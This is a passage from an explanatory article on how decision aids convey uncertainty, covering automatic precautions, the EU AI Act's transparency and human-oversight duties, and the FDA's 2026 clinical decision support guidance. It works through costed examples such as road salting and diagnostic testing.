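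The answer changes if she has a road camera that the aid can't use. Suppose with it she salts on 95% of the nights that will freeze and 40% of the others. The left side falls to $50 and the right side rises to $480, so automatic salting costs $430 a night more than leaving the decision to her.

Automatic action therefore works best when the precaution has little downside, the aid is reliable, and the person has little time or information. It also helps if someone can reverse the action, because a mistake then does less harm. Shutting down a hospital's power supply is a poor candidate for automatic action, even if the aid is usually right. Letting the person cancel an automatic precaution makes use of what she knows, but she may cancel one she needs.

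Automatic emergency braking in cars fits these conditions well. Braking sharply usually does little harm, the driver can carry on afterwards, and there is seldom time to think about a warning. Cars that brake automatically run into the vehicle in front less often than cars that only warn the driver. Needless braking is still a risk, because the car behind may not stop in time.

### What each design depends on

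| Design | What has to be true for it to be safe | Most dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with a probability | The probability is accurate near the threshold, and the person knows what the threshold is | She skips a precaution because the probability looks low |
| Withholding advice | The aid can tell when it is likely to be wrong, and the person can do better in those cases | She takes the lack of a warning as a sign of safety |
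| Prediction set | Severe dangers enter the set at or below the probability that justifies a precaution | The set omits an unlikely disaster |
| Restricted choice | The permitted actions nearly always include a good one, and always include the precaution | The person knows what to do but can't do it |
| Judgement before advice | There is time for two decisions, and the first contains useful information | She sticks to a wrong first answer |
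| Automatic precaution | The precaution costs little compared with the danger, and the person has little to add | The action does harm that she could have foreseen, or the aid fails to act and she has stopped watching |

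## What do regulators require an aid to tell its user?

Neither the European Union's AI Act nor the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on medical decision software requires an aid to state how likely each recommendation is to be right. The AI Act will require suppliers to declare how accurate an aid is overall and to let people override it. The FDA exempts some medical software from its rules if clinicians can check the reasons for the software's recommendations.

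### What the AI Act requires

Many of the duties in the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale, and safety components used in managing road traffic. According to draft guidance from the European Commission, the traffic components are included because their failure could endanger lives.

The road manager's salting aid might therefore be high-risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to components that are intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. AI meant only to improve efficiency has no safety function, so a supplier could describe the aid as a way to save salt. But the aid could still count as a safety component if a missed freeze would put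 drivers in danger.

*Article 13*, in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to give instructions to deployers, the organisations that use the AI. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, how the supplier measured this, and what circumstances could change it. They must also help people interpret the output and, "when appropriate", describe how well the system works for particular groups. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life.

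An overall accuracy figure can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose a road freezes on 20 of 200 nights. An aid that shows "no freeze" every night is right 90% of the time, and so is one that warns of 18 of the 20 freezes and raises 18 false alarms. If salting costs $1,000 a night and each freeze on an unsalted road carries a $6,000 penalty, following the first aid costs $120,000 and following the second costs $48,000. Article 13 doesn't prescribe a measure that would distinguish the two, although the supplier of the first would also have to disclose any known risks to safety.

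The manager herself may never read the instructions. *Article 14*, in the same European Commission edition, requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

None of these provisions mentions a confidence level for individual outputs. If an aid shows "80% confident", its supplier has to help users understand what the 80% refers to. A court might also decide that people can't interpret a particular system's output without a confidence estimate, but the text doesn't compel that reading.

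The duty on automation bias is unusual because it concerns what people keep in mind. A legal analysis, *Automation bias in the AI Act*, examines how hard the duty will be to enforce. It also argues that the Act focuses on suppliers and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier can warn a hospital about automation bias, but the hospital decides how long a nurse has to consider each alert.

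Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty on training. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias, or relying too much on advice, but not disuse, or relying on it too little. Disuse was the larger problem in the Kenyan clinics. Warning people about one can worsen the other, as Li, Yang and colleagues found when they told people that an AI was overconfident.

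Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two qualified people must separately verify it, unless the law treats this as disproportionate for purposes such as policing or border control. For other high-risk systems, people must be able to reject an output, but the article doesn't require anyone to check each one.

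### When these duties apply

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as road traffic, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the duties apply can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. An aid that reaches the market a month before the deadline could therefore be exempt from duties that apply to a rival launched a month later. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

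The rules for medical aids may change again before they take effect. The European Commission must specify by August 2027 where it will limit the Act's requirements because other product laws already give equal or better protection. The limits could apply to the requirements on information, oversight and accuracy.

### How the FDA treats medical decision software

In the United States, software that helps diagnose or treat disease is normally a medical device, and the FDA can require a review before anyone sells it. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts software that meets four criteria:

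1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart traces.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports health professionals or gives them recommendations.
4. It lets them review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is not legally binding, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January to replace a 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. AI that reads chest X-rays or detects atrial fibrillation from a wearable sensor fails the first criterion, so it remains a device however it expresses its results. The revision matters more for software that works from a patient's record.

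| What the software provides | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A list of options | Can be exempt | Can be exempt |
| A risk score for a disease | A device | The FDA won't enforce device rules for some scores |
| A single recommendation | A device | The FDA won't enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| An alert for an urgent decision | A device | A device |

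The new leniency applies only to software that otherwise meets the four criteria. The FDA calls it enforcement discretion, meaning the software still fails the third criterion but the agency doesn't intend to act on that failure. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency can withdraw this discretion later, and that it made these changes without asking for public comment.

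#### Risk scores

The 2022 version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* classified a probability of a specific disease as a specific diagnostic output, which made the software a device. This gave developers a reason to leave probabilities out, since a program that listed treatment options could be exempt but might lose the exemption if it also gave the patient's chance of having the disease. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the chairman of a Senate committee, thought the FDA had imposed conditions that the law arguably didn't support.

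The FDA now intends not to oversee some scores, such as one that predicts future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It still oversees a score that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours, and one that uses genetic data with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger note that the FDA doesn't make clear how far ahead a score must predict to avoid review. They also warn that scores could put patients at risk if developers haven't properly validated them.

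#### Single recommendations

The 2022 guidance raised concerns about single recommendations because a clinician who sees only one answer may be more likely to accept it without considering other evidence. The 2026 version drops that argument. One of its examples is software that gives a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable".

An unlikely diagnosis can still justify a precaution. Suppose a test costs the equivalent of $500 and missing a deadly disease costs $50,000. The test is worthwhile once the chance of the disease reaches 1%. A program that shows only the most likely diagnosis could leave out a disease with a 2% chance, even though testing for it would save $500 on average. Showing that 2%, or just listing the disease, would at least give the clinician a reason to consider the test.

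#### Urgent decisions

Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its advice. The FDA also expects automation bias to increase when time is short. An alert for sepsis or stroke therefore remains a device. The 2022 guidance also treated urgency as a reason for software to fail the third criterion. The FDA has since dropped that reason, but this changed little because failing one criterion is enough to make software a device.

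#### Information about the case at hand

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the software's general method, the data behind it and the results of studies that tested it. In the new version of its guidance, the agency asks for less technical detail than before and warns against overloading clinicians with information.

The FDA also recommends showing what is unknown about the particular patient, such as missing or unexpected data. In one example, a program tracks how far people with lung disease walk each day and reports how many days of data are missing. This recommendation is the closest thing in either the AI Act or the guidance to a request for case-by-case uncertainty. Knowing what is missing can be more useful to a clinician than a percentage such as "60% confident", because she can try to get the missing data.

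#### Advice without a reason

On the same day in January, the FDA also revised its policy on wellness products such as fitness watches. According to Gonzalez and Newberger, a watch that measures blood pressure for wellness is allowed to suggest seeing a health professional when a reading is outside a suitable range, but not to call the reading abnormal or show a clinical threshold. They expect this to confuse people. The wearer has little idea how likely it is that anything is wrong, but has to decide whether a visit to the doctor is worth the trouble.

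### Who is responsible for a wrong decision?

Supporters of stating uncertainty argue that people should be free to apply their own risk tolerance. Roulston and Smith made this case for weather forecasts, but a medical example from the FDA is stronger. The FDA describes software that estimates a patient's risk of dying within 90 days or a year of a lung transplant, so that patient and doctor can decide together. If the software only recommended a transplant, they would not see the risk they need to weigh. Two patients with the same 10% risk may reasonably choose differently if one can barely breathe and the other expects several tolerable years without surgery.

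Critics reply that the person who receives the estimate often can't check it, yet takes the blame if the decision goes wrong. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, made a broader version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that they were based on the unproven assumption that people can do this effectively. He argued that the evidence suggests otherwise, and that such policies create a false sense of security and let suppliers and agencies avoid responsibility for harm.

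Confidence scores could make this worse. Suppose an aid labels 1,000 recommendations "80% confident" and 200 are wrong, as the label implies. The supplier can cite the label to defend every error, but the clinician can't use it to tell which 200 recommendations to reject. Checking all 1,000 at ten minutes each would take about 167 hours.

The best reply to the critics is that hiding the uncertainty doesn't help the clinician check the advice. A probability can also make the supplier easier to hold to account. If an aid gives 1,000 patients a 5% chance of a disease and 150 turn out to have it, the estimates were wrong and the supplier can't blame the clinicians. A plain "no follow-up needed" is harder to judge afterwards, because sound advice sometimes turns out badly.

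But an audit comes too late to help those 150 patients. Critics can also object that the person using an aid often isn't the one at risk. For example, a road manager who accepts a 15% chance of ice is deciding for drivers who never saw that estimate.

The argument from personal choice is therefore strongest for someone like the transplant patient, who bears the risk herself and has time to ask questions, and weakest for a nurse who has a minute to respond to a sepsis alert. In line with this, the FDA doesn't count a clinician's judgement as a safeguard when she has no time to use it. The AI Act has no such rule, only a general requirement that oversight suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

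### What evidence the rules need

Green would require agencies to justify their use of an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then get public approval before adopting it. Similar evidence would help test the AI Act and the FDA's guidance.

Researchers could test the AI Act's duty on automation bias by warning some users about the bias and not others, then comparing how much right and wrong advice each group rejects. The warning would be worthwhile only if it prevented more harm than it caused. For the duty to declare accuracy to be useful, buyers would need to know how many dangers an aid misses, how many false alarms it raises, and how well calibrated it is near the threshold for action.

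Article 13 requires suppliers to explain, where relevant, how to collect and interpret a system's logs, so hospitals could use their own records to test whether overriding an aid is worthwhile. Reviewers would count the overrides that corrected an error and those that replaced sound advice, and weigh each kind by its consequences for patients.

The FDA's fourth criterion depends on whether clinicians can find faults in a recommendation once they see the basis for it. A direct test would give clinicians the explanation and their usual time per patient, include some wrong recommendations, and count how many of the wrong ones they caught. The FDA says only that developers may need usability testing "in some cases".

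To judge its leniency towards single recommendations, researchers would have to compare giving one answer with giving a list in cases where the most likely answer is wrong. For risk scores, they would have to check calibration on patients like those who will receive the scores, then see whether clinicians follow up patients whose risk is low but still high enough to justify a test.
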